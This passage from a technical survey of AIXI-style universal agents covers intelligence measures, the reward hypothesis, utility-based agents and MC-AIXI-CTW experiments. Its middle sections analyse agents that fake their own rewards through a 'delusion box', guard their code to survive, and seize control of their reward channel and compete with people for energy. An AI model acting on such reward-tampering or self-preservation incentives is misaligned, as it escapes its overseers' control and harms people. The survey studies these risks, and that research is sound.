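to its score. With $w_1 = 1/8$ and $w_2 = 1/32$ this is 3/64, and with the weights exchanged it is −21/128. Both choices are perfectly symmetric.

The simplest way to rig the measure against AIXI is to put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell. Symmetry rules this out because the dual environment, where the same action leads to heaven, has the same weight. But a rigged environment could give a small reward first and then punish the action AIXI takes in response. If AIXI would react differently to a small punishment, it can lose in the dual as well, just as $\pi$ loses in both environments of the second pair.

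Alexander and Hutter ask readers, as an exercise, to construct a machine with a further symmetry, on which renaming the actions doesn't change any environment's complexity. Renaming an agent's actions then doesn't change its score. This makes more of the environments' weights equal, but only for environments that differ just in their labels.

They also suggest that $\Upsilon$'s dependence on the machine could be an advantage. With a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs, $\Upsilon$ would measure chess intelligence. Adding the POS and NEG keywords to such a machine would make it symmetric without reducing its bias toward chess.

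In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Alexander doubted that anyone would prove a nontrivial structural property of Legg and Hutter's measure without contriving it. He expected that any property general enough to hold regardless of the specific choices made in defining the measure would be weak. The symmetry theorem partly supports this, because its proof uses only the equality of weights within each pair. The theorem would still hold if complex environments had more weight than simple ones.

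The preference for simple environments therefore needs a separate defence. Legg and Hutter appeal to Ockham's razor, arguing that people generally consider it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects this justification for the weights.

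## Is a reward in the percept enough to state a goal?

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure both assume that a goal can be given to the agent as a number, the reward, in each percept. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals fit this description.

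### The goals that rewards can express

They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The environment is not part of the goal and only limits which distributions the agent can bring about. Four of their axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
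- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ ranks distributions by its expected value. It is then easy to define rewards. When a transition $x$ (one observation and one action) follows the history $h$, the agent receives the change in utility:

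$$r(x; h) = u(hx) - u(h).$$

The rewards along a history add up to the history's utility minus the utility of the empty history, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards pursues the goal.

This reward may depend on the whole history. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the latest transition, and for these Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Written with utilities, it requires each transition $x$ to have a discount $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all histories $A$ and $B$,

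$$u(xA) - u(xB) = \gamma(x)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

Putting $x$ in front of two histories may shrink the difference in utility between them but must not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards $r(x)$ and discount factors $\gamma(x)$ with $u(xh) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$, where the empty history has utility 0.

Many simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent makes two pulls, each on a left or right lever, and its goal is to pull a different lever each time. Left–right and right–left have utility 1, and left–left and right–right have utility 0. Left–right is better than left–left, so the axiom requires a single right pull to be better than a single left pull. But right–left is better than right–right, so the axiom also requires the opposite. This goal is easy to state with a general environment that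 gives a reward of 1 after the second pull if it differs from the first.

Wyeth and Hutter say that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not hold in the history-based setting. In Bowling and colleagues' result, the environment may already depend on the whole history, and only the reward and the discount are Markov. Universal agents can therefore do without the fifth axiom. The discount weights usually used for these agents may violate it anyway. With weights of $1/t^2$, delaying the rewards by one step divides the weight of the first by 4 but that of the second by only 9/4, so no single $\gamma(x)$ fits both.

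Fixed discount weights also conflict with bounded rewards. To change utility by a given amount at step $t$, the environment has to give a reward of that amount divided by $\gamma_t$. If an event at step 1,000 is worth 0.5 and $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, the reward must be about 11,600. A goal that values late events as much as early ones therefore doesn't fit rewards between 0 and 1 under a fixed discount.

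Bowling and colleagues also show that $r$ in the theorem is unique up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying all rewards by 2 therefore leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant may change it, because the preferences also compare histories of different lengths and a longer history includes the constant more times. Adding a constant can change the goal of an agent whose percepts may stop for the same reason.

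Some goals violate the first four axioms, so even a history-dependent reward cannot express them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the hypothesis excludes values that we cannot compare or trade off. Constraints can also cause trouble, for example when a taxi company wants the highest expected fare, provided that the expected safety score is not negative.

| Option | Fare | Safety score |
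|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 1 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 2 | −1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers driving slowly because driving fast violates the constraint. Suppose it tosses a coin and leaves the taxi parked if the coin lands heads. Driving fast on tails then gives an average fare of 1 and an average safety score of 0, which satisfies the constraint. Driving slowly on tails gives an average fare of 0.5. The company now prefers driving fast, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can fall outside the hypothesis.

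### The Archimedean trap

Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-valued rewards cannot represent such structures, and that traditional reinforcement learning therefore probably will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

His argument starts from a property of the real numbers. If each number in an endless sequence exceeds the previous one by at least some fixed $r > 0$, the sequence eventually exceeds any given real number. Now suppose an agent composes music, and there are songs $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and a song $y$ significantly more beautiful than all of them. If the reward rises by at least $r$ from each song to the next, some $x_i$ must receive a higher reward than $y$. The same problem arises for a robotic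 surgeon if there is an endless series of ever worse mistakes, all significantly better than killing the patient.

For readers who doubt that beauty has this structure, Alexander offers an example from mathematical theories. Let $x_0$ be the standard axioms of arithmetic, and let each later theory add the axiom that the previous one is consistent. The theory $y$ adds to the standard axioms the statement that all the others are consistent together. No program can judge the consistency of every theory, so Alexander requires the agent to supply a proof. He concedes that the task may look contrived, but replies that the programs used to prove the halting problem unsolvable are contrived too.

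Alexander gives a counterexample to another objection, that a large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one. A red button always gives 1, and a blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and otherwise 0. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the blue button eventually stops being worthwhile. After the 1,048,576th press, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and pressing the red button that many times would give more than 1,000,000. An agent that discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$ stops pressing the blue button much sooner, after the 1,024th press.

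If only the order matters, however, real numbers are enough. The theories $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ can receive 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and $y$ can receive 1. There are only countably many finite histories, and any ranking of countably many things can be represented by numbers between 0 and 1. But this assignment loses the fixed gap between neighbours, which matters when an agent weighs a better result against a risk or a delay. Bounded rewards can't keep a fixed gap even without $y$, because only 101 levels that are 0.01 apart fit between 0 and 1.

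The conclusion about general intelligence is less well supported than the mathematics. It depends on the assumption that the reward must measure the quality of the result, but a teacher could explain the task in the observations and give a reward of 1 for each theory stronger than the previous one.

Alexander suggests learning from comparisons instead of numbers, or using a number system that includes infinite numbers. One such system, the formal Laurent series, has a unit larger than every real number, another larger than every multiple of that unit, and so on. He proves that the formal Laurent series still cannot represent some orderings. He considers the surreal numbers, a much larger system, the most promising option but hardly practical.

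Infinite rewards would also create a problem for AIXI, because it would almost always ignore the finite ones. If killing a patient has an infinite penalty, AIXI first compares actions by their expected number of deaths and considers finite rewards only to break exact ties. Such ties would be rare, because AIXI's mixture gives some weight to environments in which any given action kills someone.

### An agent that can alter its own percepts

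AIXI maximises the reward number in its percepts, whatever that number is supposed to measure. It therefore has a reason to control the source of the number if it can. *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this possibility by dividing the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box". The inner environment produces observations, which pass through the box on their way to the agent. Each action has one part for the inner environment and another that is a program for the box. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other.

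Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent believes with probability $P$ that it has such a box, and $\bar r$ is its expected reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

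$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The threshold is 2/3 for $\bar r = 0.5$ and about 0.91 for $\bar r = 0.9$. An agent that does better without the box must be more confident that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. They offer informal arguments for most of their claims and proofs only where they could.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets the reward to 1 and can leave the other information intact |
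| Goal seeker | Early arrival of observations that show success | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction seeker | Number of correct predictions | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Knowledge of its environment | Does not use the box consistently |

The goal seeker may prefer the box even if it thinks the box is unlikely to work. If success takes ten steps in the world but the box can fake it in three, and each step of delay halves the value, the goal seeker will prefer the box as long as it gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10} = 1/128$ of working.

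Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a box receives the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to keep that code unchanged. In a special case where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always gets reward 0, they argue that its optimal behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

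Like the earlier results on self-preservation, this one depends on the range of rewards. With rewards between −1 and 0, the highest reward the box could show is 0. If ceasing to run also counts as 0, the agent no longer has an incentive to survive.

### When would an agent test its reward channel?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that the problem is built into learning from rewards. People may send a high reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

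The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which presents the argument for a general audience, imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can hold a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, so it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that something will damage the camera, so a sufficiently powerful agent would compete with people for all available energy.

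Whether the agent runs the test depends on its beliefs and its discounting. Suppose the box displays 0.6, the test costs one step's reward, and the agent gives probability $q$ to the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can get 1 at every later step. The test is worthwhile if

$$\gamma\,\bigl(q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0.6\bigr) > 0.6.$$

The test is worthwhile only if $q$ exceeds about 1.5% for $\gamma = 0.99$, or 1/6 for $\gamma = 0.9$. For $\gamma = 0.5$ it is never worthwhile. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards until the test, so experience before it does not change their relative weights. If these are the only two hypotheses and the camera hypothesis takes six more bits to describe, $q$ is 1/65 and AIXI with $\gamma = 0.99$ runs the test. If it takes seven more bits, $q$ is 1/129 and the same agent does not run the test.

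In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions and considers how each might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It might collect reward without trying to, and so never ask where reward comes from |
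| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A pessimistic agent, or one kept close to imitating people, may avoid experiments |
| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that the physical signal is what counts | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may have such a bias |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | For a short-sighted agent, a test uses up much of the future it cares about |
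| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has enough actions | Sealing the agent and its operator in a room for each episode could provide such an argument |
| It can beat a weaker agent in a contest that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this unlikely to fail |

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the universal machine, because some choices could give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it expect the lowest possible reward forever if it touches the camera. Agents such as Inq, which keep trying every plan, would eventually run the test even with such a prior.

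The most contested objection is that a trained agent may not learn to optimise the reward used in its training, as *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game and then pursue it. Having found that this strategy works, it would try it elsewhere too. A reader's comment on the essay answers that forming a hypothesis about reward is different from being driven by it. For example, a monk may know that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them.

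Cohen's example shows that a good general learner must be able to seek reward, but not that it would do so when its task doesn't require it. AIXI would seek reward even then, because by definition it has no other aim.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when agents have a reason to tamper with their reward process. In one design, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen objects that the agent could still feed the function false observations, and that the paper's remedy requires people to give the agent an accurate model of the world in advance.

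### Making utility a function of the history

An agent can have its own utility function instead of receiving its goal as a signal. This does not solve the problem by itself. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker has a utility function and still deceives itself, because the function depends only on observations, which the delusion box can fake.

Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should first infer the state of the environment from its history and then calculate utility from that model. He notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but that an agent with a bad one will fail in simpler ways. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. AIXI poses a further difficulty because its models are arbitrary programs, and a designer would have to specify which part of each program represents, say, a patient's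 health.

Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent could be uncertain about its utility function and learn about the function from its history. The designer then has to specify what counts as evidence about the right utilities, instead of the utilities themselves.

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have a utility function that needs no outside goal. In the version Ring and Orseau use, the utility of a history is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the deterministic programs that fit it. The agent prefers histories that rule out as many programs as possible. Suppose two programs remain, with weights 3/4 and 1/4. An action to which both respond in the same way leaves the utility at −1. One that separates them has an expected utility of

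$$-\left(\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14\right) = -\tfrac58,$$

so the agent prefers it. The delusion box has little to offer such an agent. The agent itself wrote the program in the box, so once it knows how the box works, the output cannot surprise it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But nobody can give it a task, and it may seek out noise. If different programs predict heads and tails, each coin toss rules out half of the remaining weight, even when there is nothing useful to learn. BayesExp's information gain mostly avoids this problem because it is also measured over environments that involve chance. Those that assign the same probabilities to the coin keep the same relative weights after each toss.

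### AIXI with any continuous utility function

Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI covers these proposals in one definition. Its utility function $u$ assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history, and percepts need not contain rewards at all. Assigning utilities to finite histories settles what an interrupted history is worth. If $P_{\xi^\pi}$ is the probability distribution over complete histories, finite or infinite, that results when the policy $\pi$ interacts with AIXI's mixture $\xi$, the agent follows

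$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi,u}, \qquad V^\pi_{\xi,u} = \int u \, dP_{\xi^\pi}.$$

Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which $u$ is the discounted sum of rewards.

The definition requires $u$ to be continuous. For an infinite history $\omega$ that begins with $\omega_{1:n}$, this means that

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \inf_{\omega'} u(\omega') = \lim_{n \to \infty} \sup_{\omega'} u(\omega') = u(\omega),$$

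where $\omega'$ ranges over all histories that continue $\omega_{1:n}$. In other words, a long enough beginning determines the utility as precisely as we like. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the weight left after step $n$ shrinks to 0. "1 if the agent pulls left infinitely often, otherwise 0" is not, because no finite beginning reveals anything about it.

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy may not exist if the utility function isn't continuous. In their example, an agent can take action 0 or 1 at each step, and it receives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes action 1 at step $t$. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. As with the earlier button that works only once, waiting one more step always increases the reward but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which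 the agent waits forever, because that history has utility 0 but every finite part of it, from the first step on, can be continued to reach a utility close to 1.

With weights of $0.9^t$, the utility is continuous and an optimum exists. Acting at step 3 gives a utility of 0.486, step 4 gives 0.492 and step 5 gives 0.472, so the agent acts at step 4.

Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of an optimal policy from continuity and compactness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

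1. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the highest possible value.
2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence choose the same first action. Keep only these, and repeat for each possible history in turn. This gives a subsequence that settles on one action after every history, and these actions define a limit policy.
3. Because the space of histories is compact, continuity guarantees that for any $\varepsilon$ there is a single step $n$ after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$.
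4. Policies far enough along the subsequence act like the limit policy until step $n$, so their values differ from its value by at most $\varepsilon$. The limit policy therefore attains the highest value.

In the example with payoff $1 - 1/t$, the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on converge to "wait forever". Their values approach 1, but "wait forever" has value 0, so the third step of the proof fails.

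The designer is free to choose $u$ but still has to find a good one. Histories contain actions, so a utility function could in principle penalise any attempt to program a delusion box, though the designer would first have to recognise all such attempts.

### An agent inside its universe

Every agent discussed so far stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it, as in the loop that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. An environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, so it cannot represent an event that changes how the agent will choose.

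One remedy is to let the universal distribution predict actions as well as percepts, though *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds few useful guarantees for this approach. The agent chooses its actions by maximising value, which is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so no hypothesis in the class generates the actual actions. The analysis therefore has to treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

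*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with "universes". A universe $\lambda$ describes the agent and its surroundings together:

$$\lambda(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \lambda(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \lambda(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

In the original framework, a policy supplied the first factor and an environment supplied the second. Now each hypothesis supplies both, so the agent's own actions count as evidence, as its percepts do.

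This matters most when the universe contains similar agents. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. An agent that thinks the other's choice is independent of its own always does better by defecting. An embedded agent may believe that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $s$. Cooperating is then worth $0.6s$ and defecting $0.2s + (1-s)$, so it cooperates if $s$ exceeds about 0.71. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, because one program can describe both agents, so a prior that favours simplicity favours this kind of belief.

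Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and many reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The 2025 work argues that it is rational for embedded agents.

Like AIQI, the agent needs a grain of truth, which here means a hypothesis that matches the actual universe, including the agent. Reflective oracles again make this possible. According to Genewein and colleagues, the framework removes two limits of AIXI, which could not consider itself or other agents like it as part of the world.

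With self-prediction, a hypothesis can include damage to the agent's hardware and the resulting change in its behaviour. But self-prediction alone does not remove the incentive to control the reward signal, because an agent that still maximises a number in its percepts has reason to set that number to 1.

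## How do working approximations of AIXI encode rewards?

AIXI is incomputable, so an agent that runs on a real computer must approximate the universal mixture and the expectimax calculation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) described the first such agent, MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent predicts percepts with context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method that predicts the next bit from recent bits. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. CTW works only on bits, so the designers had to encode every reward as a bit string.

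### Writing a percept in bits

Each game has a fixed number of bits for the action, the observation and the reward. The agent reads the reward bits as an unsigned whole number, so Veness and colleagues add a constant to all rewards in games with penalties and subtract it again when they report results. The constants below are the smallest that leave no reward negative.

| Game | Rewards | Shift | Codes | Reward bits |
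|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| TicTacToe | −3, −2, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 000, 001, 011, 100, 101 | 3 |
| Cheese Maze | −10, −1, 10 | 10 | 00000, 01001, 10100 | 5 |
| Tiger | −100, −1, 10 | 100 | 0000000, 1100011, 1101110 | 7 |

In Cheese Maze, a mouse gets −1 for moving to a free cell, −10 for hitting a wall and 10 for finding the cheese. The four observation bits show whether there are walls above, to the right, below and to the left, in that order. If the mouse moves into a corridor with walls above and below, the observation is 1010. The shift adds 10 to the reward of −1, giving 9, or 01001 in binary, so the whole percept is 101001001.

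The largest penalty and the largest reward determine the number of bits. Two bits could distinguish Tiger's three rewards, but the encoding needs seven because the shifted rewards run from 0 to 110. A harder version, Extended Tiger, raises the top reward from 10 to 30, so the largest code becomes 130, which needs eight bits.

### Predicting the next bit

CTW starts from a simple estimate. If a bit has been 0 $a$ times and 1 $b$ times in some context, the probability that it will be 1 next time is

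$$\frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}.$$

A prediction suffix tree determines which earlier bits count as the context. One tree might ignore the past, while another keeps separate counts for each value of the previous bit. CTW averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth $D$ and gives more weight to trees with shorter descriptions, much as AIXI does with programs. There are already 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, but CTW computes the exact average by updating only the nodes along one path. At each node $n$ above the maximum depth, it combines two possibilities with equal weight:

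$$P^n = \tfrac12 P^n_{\text{counts}} + \tfrac12 P^{n0} P^{n1}.$$

The first term is the probability of the data if the context stops at $n$. The second is the probability if the context includes one more bit, which may be 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the context is only the agent's last action, and the agent has pulled each of two levers three times. The left lever always gave a reward of 0 and the right lever always gave 1. Keeping separate counts for the levers gives these rewards a probability of $\tfrac{5}{16} \cdot \tfrac{5}{16} = \tfrac{25}{256}$, while pooling the counts gives $\tfrac{5}{1024}$, 20 times less. CTW therefore gives separate counts a weight of 20/21. The probability of a reward of 1 from the right lever is 7/8 with separate counts and 1/2 with pooled counts, so CTW's weighted average is 6/7.

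CTW uses the agent's actions as context but never predicts them, just as environments in AIXI's mixture assign no probabilities to actions. The final version of MC-AIXI-CTW has a separate set of counts for each bit of the percept. When it predicts the third reward bit, it can use the first two as context.

### One cycle of the agent

In Cheese Maze, each cycle has three stages:

1. **Planning.** The agent simulates 500 futures, each eight steps long. For every simulated step it picks an action and then draws the nine percept bits one at a time from CTW's predictions. It updates the counts as it goes, so that a simulated future includes what the agent would learn, and afterwards restores them.
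2. **Acting.** The agent usually takes the action with the highest average simulated reward. While it is learning, it sometimes acts at random instead.
3. **Updating.** The real percept arrives, and the agent updates the counts for each of its nine bits.

The search spends more simulations on promising actions. After a simulated history $h$, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

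once it has tried every action there at least once. Here $\hat V$ is the average simulated reward, $m$ is the number of steps left, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ controls exploration within the search. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for CTW's mixture.

Shifting all rewards does not change this choice, because every simulated future has the same length and so gains the same amount. CTW's probabilities also add up to 1, so shifts cannot affect survival as they do with semimeasures. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with them. But if a designer declares too wide a range, the first term shrinks and the search spreads its simulations more evenly.

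### What the reward bits change

Veness and colleagues state that shifting the rewards loses no generality. That is true for planning with given beliefs, but the encoding can affect how the agent forms those beliefs.

The reward encoding affects how many past steps fit in memory, since the maximum depth is measured in bits. In Tiger, each step takes 11 bits (two for the action, two for the observation and seven for the reward), so a depth of 96 bits covers almost nine steps. With two-bit labels for the three rewards, it would cover 16 steps.

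Longer codes also give the agent more bits to predict. In Tiger, listening for the tiger gives a reward of −1, which has the code 1100011. After 100 occasions in the same context, the simple estimate still assigns a probability of about 0.005 to the wrong value of each bit. These errors lower the expected reward from −1 to about −1.35, because an error in the first or second bit changes the reward by 64 or 32. With a smaller range of rewards, the same errors would change the expected reward less.

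Before the agent has any data, every bit has probability 1/2, so all codes are equally likely, including those the game never uses. The expected reward per step is then 5.5 in Cheese Maze, far above the trained agent's average of 1.28, and −36.5 in Tiger. The encoding therefore makes a new agent optimistic in Cheese Maze and pessimistic in Tiger. This hardly affected the published results, because the agents in both games at first acted at random at least 99% of the time.

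Changing the shift can change what a bit means. In TicTacToe, the reward is −3 for an illegal move, −2 for a loss, and 0 for a legal move that does not end the game. With a shift of 3, the first reward bit is 1 only for a draw or a win. With a shift of 4, the codes still fit in three bits, but the first bit is 1 for every outcome except an illegal move or a loss. A sign bit would separate the outcomes in the same way, with 0 and 1 swapped. Veness and colleagues report in their shorter 2010 paper that the agent's main difficulty in this game was learning to avoid illegal moves. A shift of 4 might therefore help, because a single bit would signal an illegal move or a loss, but nobody has tried it.

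The shift also affects one of the theoretical guarantees. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the average squared error of the agent's value estimates tends to zero in environments whose fixed rules depend only on a limited number of recent steps. Their bound on this error is proportional to the square of the highest shifted reward. In Tiger, adding an unnecessary 110 to every reward would quadruple the bound without changing the game.

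### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues used one encoding for each game. Neither their study nor the later ones reran a game with a different shift, sign rule or number of reward bits, so these experiments do not test the effect of a reward convention. Legg and Veness came closest when they swapped the order of rewards and observations, which left their results qualitatively the same.

The 2011 experiments instead tested whether the agent could learn games whose rules it did not know. Each agent first learned while exploring. The researchers then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed to come close to optimal play.

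| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 Grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
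| Kuhn Poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, the best possible average reward against the opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056.

In Tiger, the agent had to learn to listen more than once before opening a door. One door hides a tiger (−100) and the other hides gold (10), and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The expected reward for opening a door is −6.5 after one answer and about 6.7 after two answers that agree. Listening until one door is two answers ahead earns about 1.08 per step, so the agent's 1.12 is optimal within the margin of chance.

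In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. The full search scored 3.97 in this game. A simpler planner, which averaged the results of random futures after each possible first action without building a search tree, scored −0.97. The two planners scored almost the same in most of the other games, which Veness and colleagues attribute to those games needing little planning.

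The 2010 version used one shared set of counts for all percept bits, so it had to infer from context whether it was predicting an observation or a reward. It needed 50,000 steps in Cheese Maze and a million in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors. This hints that how the bits are treated matters, but the two papers also used different amounts of search. The 2011 paper describes the newer version's performance as only "in some cases slightly better".

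### Partially observable Pacman

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent cannot see the maze. It perceives only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill is active. The game has about $10^{60}$ hidden states. The reward is $-1$ for moving, $-10$ for hitting a wall, $-50$ for being caught, $+10$ for eating a food pellet and $+100$ for clearing the maze. When several of these events happen at once, the agent receives the sum of their rewards.

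The observation takes 16 bits, the reward eight and the action two, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four steps. The agent still learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The agent performs poorly wherever recent bits are not enough to predict the next ones. For example, an environment that gives a reward only when the agent has pressed left and right equally often can require an arbitrarily long memory.

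### Universal agents in a gridworld

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues used the same search method to compare several universal agents, but replaced CTW with models designed for grid mazes. In the main experiments, the maze was 10 by 10 tiles, and one tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. Walking on an empty tile gave a reward of -1, and hitting a wall gave -10. For each decision, an agent simulated 600 futures of six steps. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

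An agent that followed AIXI's rule with one of these small mixtures usually did better than Thompson sampling, although only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. If Thompson sampling draws a maze whose reward is more than six steps away, the search cannot reach the reward and gives the agent no guidance on where to move. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision and looked ten steps ahead. Such short horizons make the experiment a poor test of the asymptotic theorems.

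The researchers gave the agents the lowest and highest possible rewards in advance so that the search could scale its values. Knowledge-seeking agents generate their own rewards, so the researchers had to work out the range. One such agent's reward was the negative logarithm of a percept's probability, which grows without limit as the percept becomes less likely. The researchers had to choose an arbitrary maximum, and they warn that planning for this agent will be problematic in many environments.

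### From recent bits to logical features

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) extends CTW so that its context can consist of answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether infections have risen since the last step. A selection procedure keeps the questions that help to predict rewards, and treats each reward value as a separate class so that common rewards do not outweigh rare but important ones. Adding a constant to every reward would leave these classes unchanged, but rounding could merge them. CTW then predicts the bits of the reward as before, so adding a constant could still affect learning at that stage.

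Their main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people, with 11 possible actions: vaccinating or quarantining different groups, or doing nothing. The agent chose from 1,489 candidate questions and outperformed two baseline methods. The reward at each step was

$$r = -\lambda \cdot (\text{positive tests}) - (\text{cost of the action}),$$

with a bonus for ending the epidemic. With $\lambda = 10$ and a weak vaccine, the agent quarantined people at almost every step. With $\lambda = 1$, it intervened less. This is a change of goal, because $\lambda$ sets how much an infection matters compared with the cost of preventing it. A change of convention would have kept that trade-off and altered only how the numbers were written.

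### Recent work

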